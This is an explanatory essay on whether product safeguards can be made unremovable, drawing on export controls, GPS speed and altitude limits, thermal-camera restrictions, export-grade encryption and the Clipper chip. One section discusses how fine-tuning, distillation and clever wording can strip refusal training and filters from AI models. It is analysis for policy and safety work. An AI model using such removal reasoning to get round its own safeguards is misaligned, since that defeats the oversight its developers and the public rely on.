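# Can safeguards be built into AI products so that customers cannot remove them?

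## What a safeguard customers cannot remove would be

A built-in limit is a technical restriction in a product that caps its performance or blocks a particular use. For decades governments have let companies sell sensitive equipment abroad on condition that it had such a limit. Since 2023 developers and researchers have similarly been trying to give artificial intelligence (AI) models safety behaviour that remains even when a customer has a copy of the model or can train it further. Much of the vocabulary for judging those attempts comes from export control and computer security.

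### Dual-use goods and export licences

A dual-use good is a product, program or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a radar or an advanced computer chip. The official US wording, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, also covers uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Governments seldom want to ban the sale of such goods outright, since most buyers are harmless and exporters depend on the sales. Instead, they require a licence to send a particular item to a particular buyer, often with conditions on how the buyer may use it.

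In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues these licences. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State each recommend approving, denying or returning an application. Disagreements go to a dispute process. BIS records the decision and then monitors compliance with the conditions. It also maintains the Entity List, a register of parties it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. BIS officers may visit a buyer before a shipment or inspect the goods afterwards.

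Those visits are few. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025 and 1,840 checks on buyers in fiscal 2025 in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. That is roughly one check for every seventeen applications, though the two periods don't quite coincide, and an officer on a visit mostly learns what the buyer is doing that day. The main appeal of a limit inside the machine is that it works every day, including in places no inspector will ever see. BIS has also tried measures that fall between inspections and built-in limits. Officials interviewed for *Digitizing Export Controls*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recalled early machine-tool licences that restricted what the tool could make and required the user to print a record of its work for BIS to review.

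One country's licensing rules do little if companies in another country can sell the same thing without a licence, so exporting states coordinate. From 1949 they did so through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for present controls on China, recounts that CoCom never became a treaty and that members broke its rules. In 1987 US analysts noticed unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery.

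CoCom's 17 members closed it on 31 March 1994. By its own account, the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, began work in 1996 and now has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. Members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus, and each state decides for itself whether to allow a sale. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries formed in 1987, is narrower. Its 35 members focus on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and require export licences for a long list of parts and software. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding with no legal force.

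Control lists of this kind rely heavily on numerical thresholds. Once a government sets a threshold for range, speed or precision, a manufacturer has a reason to build a version just below it.

### Four designs

There are four ways to build that version, and they differ in who ends up holding whatever it takes to go past the limit.

The product may lack the capability. A small car with a small engine cannot reach 250 kilometres an hour, and an owner who wants that speed has to find another engine and rebuild much of the car around it.

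A capability may be present in a product but switched off. Many electric bicycles in Europe have a motor that could push the rider well past 25 kilometres an hour and software that cuts the motor at that speed. The owner has paid for everything needed to go faster except a way to change the setting. Satellite receivers that stop working above a set speed are designed the same way.

A third possibility is a supplier lock, a limit that only the supplier can lift, usually with a code or key. For example, some mobile phones work on only one company's network until the company issues an unlock code, and some machine tools shut down if someone moves them and will not restart until the maker provides a code.

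Alternatively, the supplier can keep the capability on its own premises. Someone who uses a web search engine gets answers but not the index or the computers behind it, so the company can refuse the next query or change its rules at any time.

Unlike the driver of the small car and the user of the search page, the cyclist and the phone owner have the capability. They have it at home and can spend as long as they like trying to get past whatever blocks it. Computer scientists recognized this difficulty early. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for keeping some control over what people do with data after they receive it. They wrote that systems attempting this were rare and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

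### Three ways round a limit

A customer can try to get past a control in three broad ways. Modification means changing the product itself, as when the cyclist replaces the software. Diversion means moving the product to a forbidden user or place. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Substitution means obtaining or building an equivalent without the limit. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how the Chinese company Huawei developed its own operating system, among other things, when Washington cut it off from American technology.

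Removal cost is the money, skill, time and lost performance needed to take a safeguard out. An older term in computer security is "work factor", which Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* traces to Saltzer and Schroeder. Lost performance counts because removing a safeguard in an afternoon is of little use to a customer if it ruins the product.

A safeguard that is expensive to remove does not necessarily protect well. Schneier (1999) gave the general rule in *Attack Trees*: when an attacker can choose between several routes, a system is only as secure as the cheapest one. If M, D and S are the costs of modification, diversion and substitution to a particular buyer, the safeguard protects only up to the smallest of the three, min(M, D, S).

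Suppose a company makes a survey drone that can fly 50 kilometres, but the only version it sells abroad has software that turns it back at 5 kilometres. A foreign buyer wants the full range. Paying an engineer to work out how to defeat the software costs $40,000, and applying the method then costs $200 per drone. Smuggling the full-range version out of the home market costs an extra $15,000 per drone. A rival firm in a third country sells a comparable drone with no such limit for $9,000 more.

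| Way round the limit | Cost for one drone | Cost for ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | $40,200 | $42,000 |
| Diversion | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Substitution | $9,000 | $90,000 |

The limit is worth $9,000 against a buyer of one drone. Making the software twice as hard to defeat would not change that figure, but persuading the rival to adopt the same limit would raise it to $15,000. Schneier's own example, a safe, works the same way. If bribing the person who knows the combination costs $20,000, and a pay rise increases that to $80,000, the cost of getting in rises only to $60,000, because threats are then cheaper than the bribe.

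For a buyer of ten drones, modification beats the rival's offer. It has a large fixed cost but a tiny cost per unit, so it is the better deal from five drones upward. If the engineer publishes the method, no one who comes later has to pay the fixed cost, and the limit is worth $200.

Manufacturers worry particularly about the substitution row. Experts CSIS interviewed about a device to track and lock exported machines thought a manufacturer might fit one only if a licence required it and no foreign competitor sold an equivalent machine without it. Designers tend to worry about the modification row, perhaps too much. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove has been met because someone must have thought of every threat. They added that concentrating on one mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat may create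 false confidence in the rest of the system.

### What an AI customer holds

Current AI models are networks of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the weights together are the trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

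Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it costs far less than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Refusal training uses the same method to make a model decline harmful requests. Trainers reward the refusals they want and penalise harmful answers, which changes the model's weights. These are ordinary weights rather than a separate safety component, so more training can change them again.

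Developers usually also add safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers. How much protection either kind of safeguard gives depends on how the customer accesses the model.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the supplier's computers and the customer reaches them over a network. The supplier can filter and log requests, close accounts, and withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show the control a supplier loses by giving the weights away. Customers can still try to get around a hosted model's refusals with clever wording. They can also collect its answers and train a smaller model on them, a method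 called distillation. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation as a cheap way to spread advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights are private, so hosting a model does not prevent customers from replacing it with one trained on its answers.

Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the supplier trains the model on them, and the customer gets private use of the altered version. The customer has then changed the weights even though they never left the supplier's computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads therefore leaves the more basic weakness in place, because the risk extends to any model that customers are allowed to fine-tune. That seems right, though the supplier can inspect the examples and withdraw the altered model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that researchers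 have removed safety training from a hosted model in this way, but adds that doing so with public weights is far cheaper and that nobody can reverse it.

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues note that users can then trivially disable external filters. When they wrote, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month. A developer can release a private model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this irreversibility as a defining feature of the risk. They also warn that a customer can wear away safeguards by accident when fine-tuning a model on ordinary data.

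An open-weight model with refusal training is like the electric bicycle, because the customer has the capability but it is switched off. A hosted model is like the search engine. The equivalent of the small engine would be a model that never learned dangerous material because the developer kept it out of the training data. The equivalent of the supplier lock would be weights that run only with a key the supplier controls. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) judged that efforts to deny access to technology that is almost entirely software were likely to fail, and that code to stop such technology from operating in specified circumstances was still speculative. Most of the experiments relevant to that judgement came later.

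### By whom, at what cost, for how long

No safeguard is strictly impossible to remove from a model whose weights customers hold. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Safeguards therefore have to be judged by how hard they are to remove. Schneier thought the word "security" was meaningless without "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?", and for safeguards we should also ask how much effort and money removal would take.

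A hobbyist with one rented computer, a criminal group, a company or a state might try to remove a safeguard. For a physical product, it makes sense to consider each separately, because each has to do the work on its own machines. Model weights are different because they are files, which can be copied for almost nothing. Tse and colleagues observe that once somebody has made a version without the safeguards, it can spread to many users. Those users don't have to repeat the work, so whether an open-weight model's safeguards hold probably depends on the most skilled person willing to share the result. However, the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune at all, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups.

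The cost estimate also has to account for the other two routes. A safeguard that costs $1 million to remove adds very little protection if customers can download an equally capable model without it for free, but it may add a great deal if no such model exists.

The main effect of export controls has been delay. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export-control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union of about two to five years. The comparable gap in AI is shorter. Open-weight models tend to trail the best private ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A safeguard on a leading hosted model may therefore have only those months before customers can download a model with similar capabilities. A safeguard inside an open-weight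 model has to last longer, because copies stay in circulation. It must withstand removal methods that nobody has invented yet, for as long as the capability it blocks remains dangerous.

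## Satellite receivers and thermal cameras limited by firmware, from the 1990s

Many satellite receivers and thermal cameras are capable of higher performance than their owners can use. The limit is usually in the firmware, the software stored in a device to run it, and sometimes the restricted and unrestricted versions have the same hardware. Makers have set these limits for more than thirty years, so the devices are good examples of what happens to a capability that is present but switched off.

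### How a receiver cuts itself off

A receiver for the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation network, transmits nothing. It picks up signals from satellites that each broadcast their own position and the time, and it works out its distance from each satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. If satellite *i* is at position sᵢ and the receiver is at x, the measured distance is

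ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cδ

where c is the speed of light and δ is the error of the receiver's own cheap clock. That leaves four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), which is why a receiver needs at least four satellites. Altitude follows from the coordinates and a model of the Earth's shape.

A receiver calculates its speed from the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when the receiver moves towards or away from its source. A receiver moving towards a satellite at 515 metres per second picks up the signal at a frequency about 2,700 hertz higher than a stationary one would, on a carrier of roughly 1.6 billion hertz. The receiver again combines measurements from four satellites to work out its full speed and direction.

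Before it reports a position, the firmware calculates the receiver's speed and altitude and compares them with fixed limits. The receiver stops reporting positions if its speed is above about 1,000 knots (515 metres per second) or its altitude is above about 18,000 metres. In some designs, it stops only when both limits are exceeded. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who used commercial receivers in low Earth orbit in the early 1990s, found that the signal-tracking parts could handle far higher speeds and altitudes than the software allowed.

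The limits were meant to keep cheap receivers out of ballistic missiles. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile needs a speed of about √(gR) when its engine cuts off to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 300 kilometres, the MTCR's threshold, that is about 1,700 metres per second, more than three times the speed limit. The limits offer no protection against subsonic cruise missiles, which fly close to the ground at about the speed of an airliner, far below both the altitude and speed limits.

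### Either value, or both

Hobbyists call the limits of 1,000 nautical miles an hour and 60,000 feet (18,288 metres) the "CoCom limits", after the Cold War export committee, but they apparently came from the receiver industry. American manufacturers proposed them around 1991, in talks with MTCR governments, to separate ordinary commercial receivers from ones that could guide a ballistic missile. CoCom's own rules of September 1991 exempted nearly all GPS equipment from its export controls unless it handled encrypted signals or had a special antenna for resisting jamming.

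The US Munitions List, the register of goods that Washington treats as military, covered receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more. Because both conditions had to be met, a receiver could keep working at any height as long as it was moving below 1,000 knots. Inventek Systems' *What does the GPS firmware do with the acceleration / speed*, the company's reply to a customer who wanted to reach 135,000 feet, describes firmware that stops reporting position when the receiver is too high and too fast at the same time. The firmware also applies a separate speed cap of 600 metres per second at every altitude.

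Other makers disabled navigation when a receiver exceeded either limit. Raveon's *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, written for buyers of its radio trackers, explains that the Trimble receiver inside them disables navigation results above 1,000 knots or above 18,000 metres, then resets continuously until it is back under the limit. A participant in *Question about ZED-F9P GPS implementation*, a thread on the electronics supplier SparkFun's forum, suggested that stopping at either value was the easiest way for a manufacturer to be sure of complying with the regulations. That seems plausible, since losing a few customers who fly balloons matters less to a manufacturer than the risk of having exported a missile part.

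The difference matters for anything high and slow or low and fast. With rounded, illustrative figures:

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Stops at either value | Stops only above both | Stops above 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic cruise missile | 100 m | 250 m/s | works | works | works |
| Weather balloon | 30,000 m | 30 m/s | stops | works | works |
| Supersonic cruise missile | 10,000 m | 700 m/s | stops | works | stops |
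| Ballistic missile at engine cut-off | 30,000 m | 1,700 m/s | stops | stops | stops |

The strict reading disables the receiver on a weather balloon, which was not a concern, and the loose reading leaves the receiver working on a fast missile that stays low. A speed limit alone gives the right result in every row except the first.

Balloonists learned in flight that some receivers applied the strict reading of the export limit, but that limit did not cause every cutoff. In *ZOE-M8Q GPS-15193*, another SparkFun thread, a user reports that a receiver stopped giving its position and altitude as the balloon passed 10,000 metres and resumed when the payload dropped. That is far below 18,000 metres, so the likely cause is a lower ceiling set by the manufacturer, as some modules have. The solution was to buy a different receiver. A contributor to the ZED-F9P thread had flown that model on balloons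 to well over 30 kilometres, and quotes a data sheet from its Swiss maker, u-blox, that lists limits of 50,000 metres and 500 metres per second.

Customers with a good reason could also get the limit lifted. The NASA engineers had receivers that stopped at 20,000 metres and 400 metres per second, a lower speed limit than any rule required. They signed an agreement not to export the receivers, and the limits were removed. Green (1996), in *Export laws don't just affect crypto*, a message to a mailing list of cryptography activists, quoted the small print for a receiver capped at 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots. Buyers in the United States could get versions that worked at up to 25,000 nautical miles an hour (about 12,900 metres per second), which is faster than a satellite in low orbit.

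A foreign missile designer who wanted an unrestricted GPS receiver could therefore smuggle one out of the United States instead of altering the firmware. A GPS receiver fits in a pocket. For that buyer, the firmware limit added at most the expense and risk of smuggling.

### One number instead of two

American rules no longer include the altitude test. The United States removed the 60,000-foot and 1,000-knot wording from its Munitions List in 2014. In 2016 it moved the entry for military receivers to the list's category for guidance equipment, according to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), a presentation from the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce.

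The remaining limit, which follows the MTCR, is a speed of 600 metres per second. Entry 7A105 of the Commerce Control List, the American list of dual-use goods, covers civilian receivers "designed or modified for airborne applications" that can provide navigation information above that speed. Regardless of speed, it also covers receivers designed for missiles and some airborne receivers that can decrypt government signals or resist jamming. Military receivers have their own entry on the Munitions List, which uses the same speed threshold to classify some of them as missile technology. Ordinary commercial receivers typically fall under 7A994, a much less strictly controlled category.

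This improves on both older versions. Working on a balloon at 40,000 metres no longer makes a receiver suspect, and the speed test does not apply to receivers for cars or phones, since they were not designed for aircraft. Many modules kept the old cut-offs anyway. Few customers notice them, so manufacturers have had little reason to rewrite the firmware.

### Receivers without a manufacturer

The firmware limit works only if the company that makes the receiver installs it. A general-purpose digital radio records whatever signals it is tuned to and leaves the interpretation to software. Because the civilian GPS signal is public and people have published free programs that compute positions from it, a hobbyist can build a receiver with no speed or altitude limit from parts intended for other uses.

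Philip Hahn and Paul Breed, two amateur rocket builders, tried this in the mid-2010s. They put a cheap radio and a small computer on high-powered rockets and recorded the raw GPS signal, from which they could reconstruct the rocket's path afterwards. Calculating its position during the flight was harder and still caused problems on a later attempt. Hahn also simulated the signals that a receiver would pick up aboard a small Japanese orbital rocket, far beyond both old limits. The home-made receiver recovered the whole trajectory from these signals, but the simulation left out vibration, interference and thermal noise.

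Only the live position is useful for guidance. Hahn and Breed had also flown commercial receivers, which failed to work properly even on flights that stayed under the limits, so the physical stress of launch may have been a bigger problem for them than firmware. Still, a government laboratory has far more money and patience than two hobbyists, and this approach does not require breaking into a manufacturer's product.

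There seems to be no public record of a missile programme defeating the limit, either by altering a civilian receiver or by building a substitute. This is only weak evidence that the limit worked, because a programme that defeated it would have kept quiet, and one that never tried would also have left no record. Ballistic missiles had also flown for decades on inertial guidance, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers instead of satellites. The lack of a fast GPS receiver may have made a missile less accurate or delayed its development, but it could not have stopped a designer from building one.

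### Nine frames a second

Thermal cameras form images from heat, so they work in complete darkness. Firefighters, building inspectors and soldiers use them. The common uncooled type has a grid of microbolometers, tiny detectors that produce a signal when infrared radiation changes their temperature.

Hong Kong's strategic trade law closely follows the international lists. Entry 6A003 in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 6—Sensors and "Lasers"* controls cameras with these detectors but exempts any with "a maximum frame rate equal to or less than 9 Hz", or nine images a second.

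The list gives no reason for that number, but the likely reason is movement. A car crossing the view at 20 metres per second travels 2.2 metres between images at 9 hertz, but only about 0.7 metres at 30 hertz. A picture that jumps by half a car's length matters little to someone looking for a leaking roof, but it is a serious handicap for a gunner tracking the car or a system steering something into it. Frame rate therefore separates civilian from military uses better than picture quality would, since an inspector and a gunner both want a sharp image.

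A camera qualifies for the exemption based on its maximum frame rate, and the note does not require that the restriction be hard to remove. Software that removes it is controlled separately under entry 6D003(c), which covers programs designed or modified to take these cameras past 9 hertz.

Cameras for cars get a different exemption, with a much stricter limit. Drivers need a smooth picture to spot a pedestrian at night, and 9 hertz is too slow for that, so the list allows faster cameras if they meet several conditions. Each pixel must cover an angle of at least 2 milliradians, so that a person half a metre wide fills a single pixel at 250 metres. The lens must be fixed, and the camera cannot have a small display held to the eye. It must serve only to help the driver of a civilian passenger vehicle weighing less than 4,500 kilograms, and must operate only in the vehicle it was made for or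 in an authorised test facility. It must also have a mechanism that "forces the camera not to function" once someone takes it out of that vehicle.

This last condition is meant to prevent diversion. Without it, anyone could buy a car, even a wrecked one, and remove a good night-vision camera. The list leaves the design of the mechanism to the manufacturer.

Related notes in the same entry are stricter. One, for cameras with a more sensitive type of detector, exempts equipment that neither displays nor outputs a viewable image, but only if removing the detector from the camera makes the detector permanently inoperable. The rule requires this because the detector is the expensive and militarily useful part. By comparison, the 9-hertz exemption looks more like a way to define a product category than a security measure.

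### The FLIR camera that was already the expensive one

A software limit may be cheap to remove when the hardware behind it is complete, as owners of a thermal camera showed in 2013. FLIR, an American manufacturer, sold its E4 model for about $1,000 and its E8 for about $6,000. An engineer known as Mike took an E4 apart and found the same circuits as in the E8. With help from members of an electronics forum, he changed the camera's software so that it ran as the more expensive model, without any new parts. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, reported that the picture went from 80 pixels across to 320 by 240.

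The limit was commercial. FLIR charged different customers different prices for nearly the same device, and the owners restored the resolution it had switched off. They did not defeat an export control, and the 9-hertz exemption does not concern resolution anyway. Hobbyists did not break the rules on night vision, although people sometimes tell the story that way.

The FLIR E4 case still shows how much effort it takes to remove a firmware limit. The first person had to do some real investigation, but once the forum had published the result, later owners had to do very little. They lost no performance, because the manufacturer had already built and tested the better camera. One commenter at Hackaday thought FLIR might not mind, since it was selling large numbers of E4s to people who would never have paid for an E8. A government relying on the same kind of software to keep a capability from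 a foreign army would have to mind.

Manufacturers like firmware limits because a single design lets them stock fewer parts and buy components in bulk at lower prices. If FLIR had put a cheaper, less capable sensor in the cheaper camera, hobbyists would have had nothing to unlock, but FLIR would have had to buy and manage two sensors.

### Slow cameras for military buyers

Since 2009, BIS has had a special rule for cameras going to military users, which applies even to cameras limited to 9 hertz. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the August 2026 version in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras, systems*. An exporter who knows that a 9-hertz camera is for a foreign military user needs a licence unless the destination is in Country Group A:1, a set of close partners. "Military user" includes national police and intelligence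 organisations as well as the armed forces. An exporter also needs a licence if the camera will become part of certain foreign military goods, with only Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom exempt. BIS judges both kinds of application by the policies that govern arms exports.

A 9-hertz camera is too slow to aim with, but it is still useful for the many military tasks involving things that hardly move, such as watching a road at night or finding a warm engine under a tree. Army technicians might also remove the restriction, and a military factory could buy the cameras for their detectors and discard the rest. The rule lets BIS demand a licence for particular buyers, in a paragraph that mentions the danger of diversion and of unauthorised use in military goods.

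BIS has both tightened and relaxed its licence requirements. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) expanded the requirements for certain infrared items going to military users. In March 2024, the agency's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* relaxed them for close partners. Before that, only Canada was exempt. Nixon Peabody (2024), a law firm, gives the German armed forces as an example of a customer that can now buy a 9-hertz camera without a licence. The firm reports that BIS made the change because these cameras had become mainstream products, commonly used in the pandemic to check people entering buildings for fever, and because the agency had been approving the applications without denying any.

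That last detail suggests that the restriction on close allies had little effect. The remaining rule is more defensible because it covers buyers whom the United States might refuse. It also implies that limiting a product's speed is no substitute for deciding who should have it.

### Controls on the key

Once governments exempt a firmware-limited product from export controls, whatever removes the limit becomes the sensitive item. This may be a program, or a code of a few characters that a supplier can email. Several control lists now cover such programs and codes directly, and encryption rules are similar for products that need a key to activate their encryption.

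The clearest wording concerns very fast cameras, which can record more than 225,000 frames a second or take exposures of 50 billionths of a second. Weapons designers can use them to study explosions. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list does not control a capable camera if hardware, software or "technology" holds it below the threshold and lifting the limit requires a return to the original manufacturer, special software, or a key or code. The list does control that software, in entry 6D203, and the keys and codes, in 6E203. The exemption therefore requires a supplier lock, so a camera whose owner could lift the limit through a menu option would not qualify.

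Export controls treat frequency converters, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply, in the same way. They are common in factories, but the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium also need motors running at high, steady frequencies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 countries coordinate their nuclear export controls, revised its entry on converters in 2012. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the American version in *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2014). Entry 3A225 covers converters that can drive a motor with a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, at 600 hertz or more, while holding the frequency to within 0.2 per cent. It includes a note that exporters should consider software constraints as well as hardware ones when deciding whether a converter reaches that level.

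A second American entry, 3D202, covers software and encryption keys or codes specially designed to raise a less capable converter to the controlled level of performance. The European Union lists the software under 3D225 and the codes and keys under 3E225. An exporter who sends a key abroad without the necessary licence can face penalties, just as for shipping a machine.

Without this rule, a company could ship a slow converter and later email the customer the code that removes its speed limit. The rule works as long as the supplier is the only source of the code. If customers bypass the limit themselves, as the FLIR owners did, there may be no shipment or exporter to which the rule applies.

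Manufacturers have designed their products closely around the threshold. According to Fuji Electric's product page *FRENIC-Ace (E3)*, this general-purpose converter shuts off above 599 hertz because of export rules. KEB's *Product Description* states that its converter can reach 1,600 hertz if the user changes the operating mode, and that this version needs export authorisation under 3A225. *Output frequency limitation status is not set as expected*, a support note from the German company Lenze about a software fault, states that the 599-hertz limit exists only in drives with one type designation.

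## Encryption weakened for export, 1992 to 2015

In the 1990s American companies sold much of their software in two versions, with strong encryption for customers at home and weak encryption for customers abroad. This built-in limit was unusual because it weakened the customer's own protection, whereas a slow thermal camera just gives its owner a worse picture. Anyone with enough computers could read messages protected by the weak encryption, including people the government never meant to help.

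### Counting keys

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a secret string of ones and zeros. Someone without the key can still read the message by trying every possible key until one works, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. For a machine that tests a billion keys a second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
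|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

On average, a search succeeds about halfway through.

The reason for the weak version was legal, since going from 40 bits to 128 costs a software company practically nothing. American law treated encryption as a munition. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Matt Blaze (2011) recalls that companies could freely make and sell it in the United States but needed a State Department licence to export it or to put a free program online for download. In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software that used either of two named ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits.

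The American version of Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, used 128-bit keys. The export version also generated 128-bit keys, but it sent 88 of the bits unencrypted at the start of each connection, leaving an eavesdropper only 40 to guess. Every copy therefore contained the strong cipher, much as the cheaper FLIR camera contained the circuits of the expensive one.

### Eight days in 1995

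In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney recorded a connection that used Netscape's export-grade encryption and challenged members of a mailing list to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist who did cryptography as a hobby, found the key in eight days. He used 112 workstations and a few parallel computers that he already had access to at three institutions. Three people working together in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found it two hours earlier.

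Later searches were much faster, as the records collected by Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, show:

| Search | Key length | Time | Average keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995, Doligez | 40 bits | 8 days | 850,000 |
| August 1995, about 200 volunteers | 40 bits | 31.8 hours | 4.5 million |
| January 1997, Ian Goldberg | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| 1997, volunteers with thousands of computers | 56 bits | about 90 days | 4.8 billion |
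| July 1998, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation | 56 bits | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999, the same machine and volunteers | 56 bits | 22 hours | 199 billion |

A machine that tested 40-bit keys at the speed in the last row would try all of them in about six seconds. The 56-bit results should not have surprised anyone, because, as Clayton notes, Michael Wiener had published a detailed design in 1993 for a $1 million machine that would find a 56-bit key every 3.5 hours. Even so, the US government did not announce that it would free 56-bit products from most controls until September 1998, two months after the Foundation's success.

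Doligez concluded that the export version was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break but strong enough to resist amateurs, and that it failed to resist amateurs. A reply, *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995), objected that there were hundreds of cheaper ways to get a credit card number than running 120 workstations. Netscape made the same point, estimating that the computing time cost about $10,000 per message.

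This argument follows Schneier's rule about the cheapest route, and it was right for credit cards in 1995. Doligez himself thought the browser was still quite safe for a card number, though not for a bank account password. But the argument depended on the price of the search, which was falling quickly. A student using another company's hardware later repeated it for $584.

### Getting the strength back

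These searches showed what the limit exposed people to, but none of them removed it. A foreign customer who wanted full-strength encryption could get it by modification, diversion or substitution, at almost no cost.

In 1997 the US government let Netscape and Microsoft put a kind of supplier lock into their export browsers that allowed 128-bit keys only with banks that held a special certificate. A free program written outside the United States soon altered Netscape's export browser to use 128-bit keys with any site that supported them. The program took a few minutes to install and removed none of the browser's features. People also put copies of the American version on foreign servers, where anyone could download them.

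Foreign substitutes were available even earlier. American law could not stop programmers abroad from writing software based on published mathematics. Eric Young, an Australian programmer in Brisbane and one of the three people to beat Doligez, had co-written a free implementation of Netscape's protocol without the limit. By 1995 the British company MarketNet had a server with 128-bit security.

James Lewis worked on the encryption rules of 2000 as a Commerce Department official and now writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He argues that foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the controls ended, and that some attracted customers by advertising their products as free of American export rules. He gives no sales figures, so it is hard to tell how far the displacement went.

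### Clipper

The government also tried allowing strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which companies could build into telephones and computers and export freely. The safeguard was in tamper-resistant hardware instead of software that a customer could edit.

The chip encrypted data with 80-bit keys using Skipjack, a secret cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a 128-bit block called a Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for that conversation (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a number calculated from other data so that the receiver could detect an invalid field. The chip encrypted the conversation key with a key unique to that chip, then encrypted the whole field with a key common to all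 the chips.

To listen in, investigators would record the call and use the common key to read the serial number. They would then take the number to two federal agencies, each of which held half of that chip's unique key. The two halves together would unlock the conversation key. To make sure callers sent the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA gave him a prototype card containing a related chip. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes an attack that used only the card's normal interface, without breaching its tamper-resistant packaging. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could check a field only by its 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. Blaze produced false fields that the chip accepted but that were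 useless to a wiretapper. This took about 42 minutes on average with one card and would take less than 45 seconds with 60.

A 42-minute wait made the method impractical for telephone calls, though it might be acceptable for e-mail or stored files. Blaze thought telephone calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. He also expected that someone with modest expertise could write a software patch that others could install with little or no skill, as had happened with pirate cable-television decoders.

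The flaw was difficult to repair. The 128-bit field had no room for a longer checksum. To make room, engineers would have had to either enlarge the field and redesign many components, or drop part of the encrypted conversation key, which would have slowed wiretapping. They could have lengthened each check from 38 milliseconds to two seconds, but that would have annoyed honest users and made cheating take only about fifty times as long. If the chip had been built to destroy itself after too many false fields, an enemy could have disabled it by injecting noise into the line.

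Looking back in 2011, Blaze thought Clipper would probably have failed even with a sounder design. Its database of keys would have been an attractive target for spies. Clipper also needed special hardware at a time when software could encrypt data for almost nothing. Criminals had little reason to choose a system the government had announced it could read.

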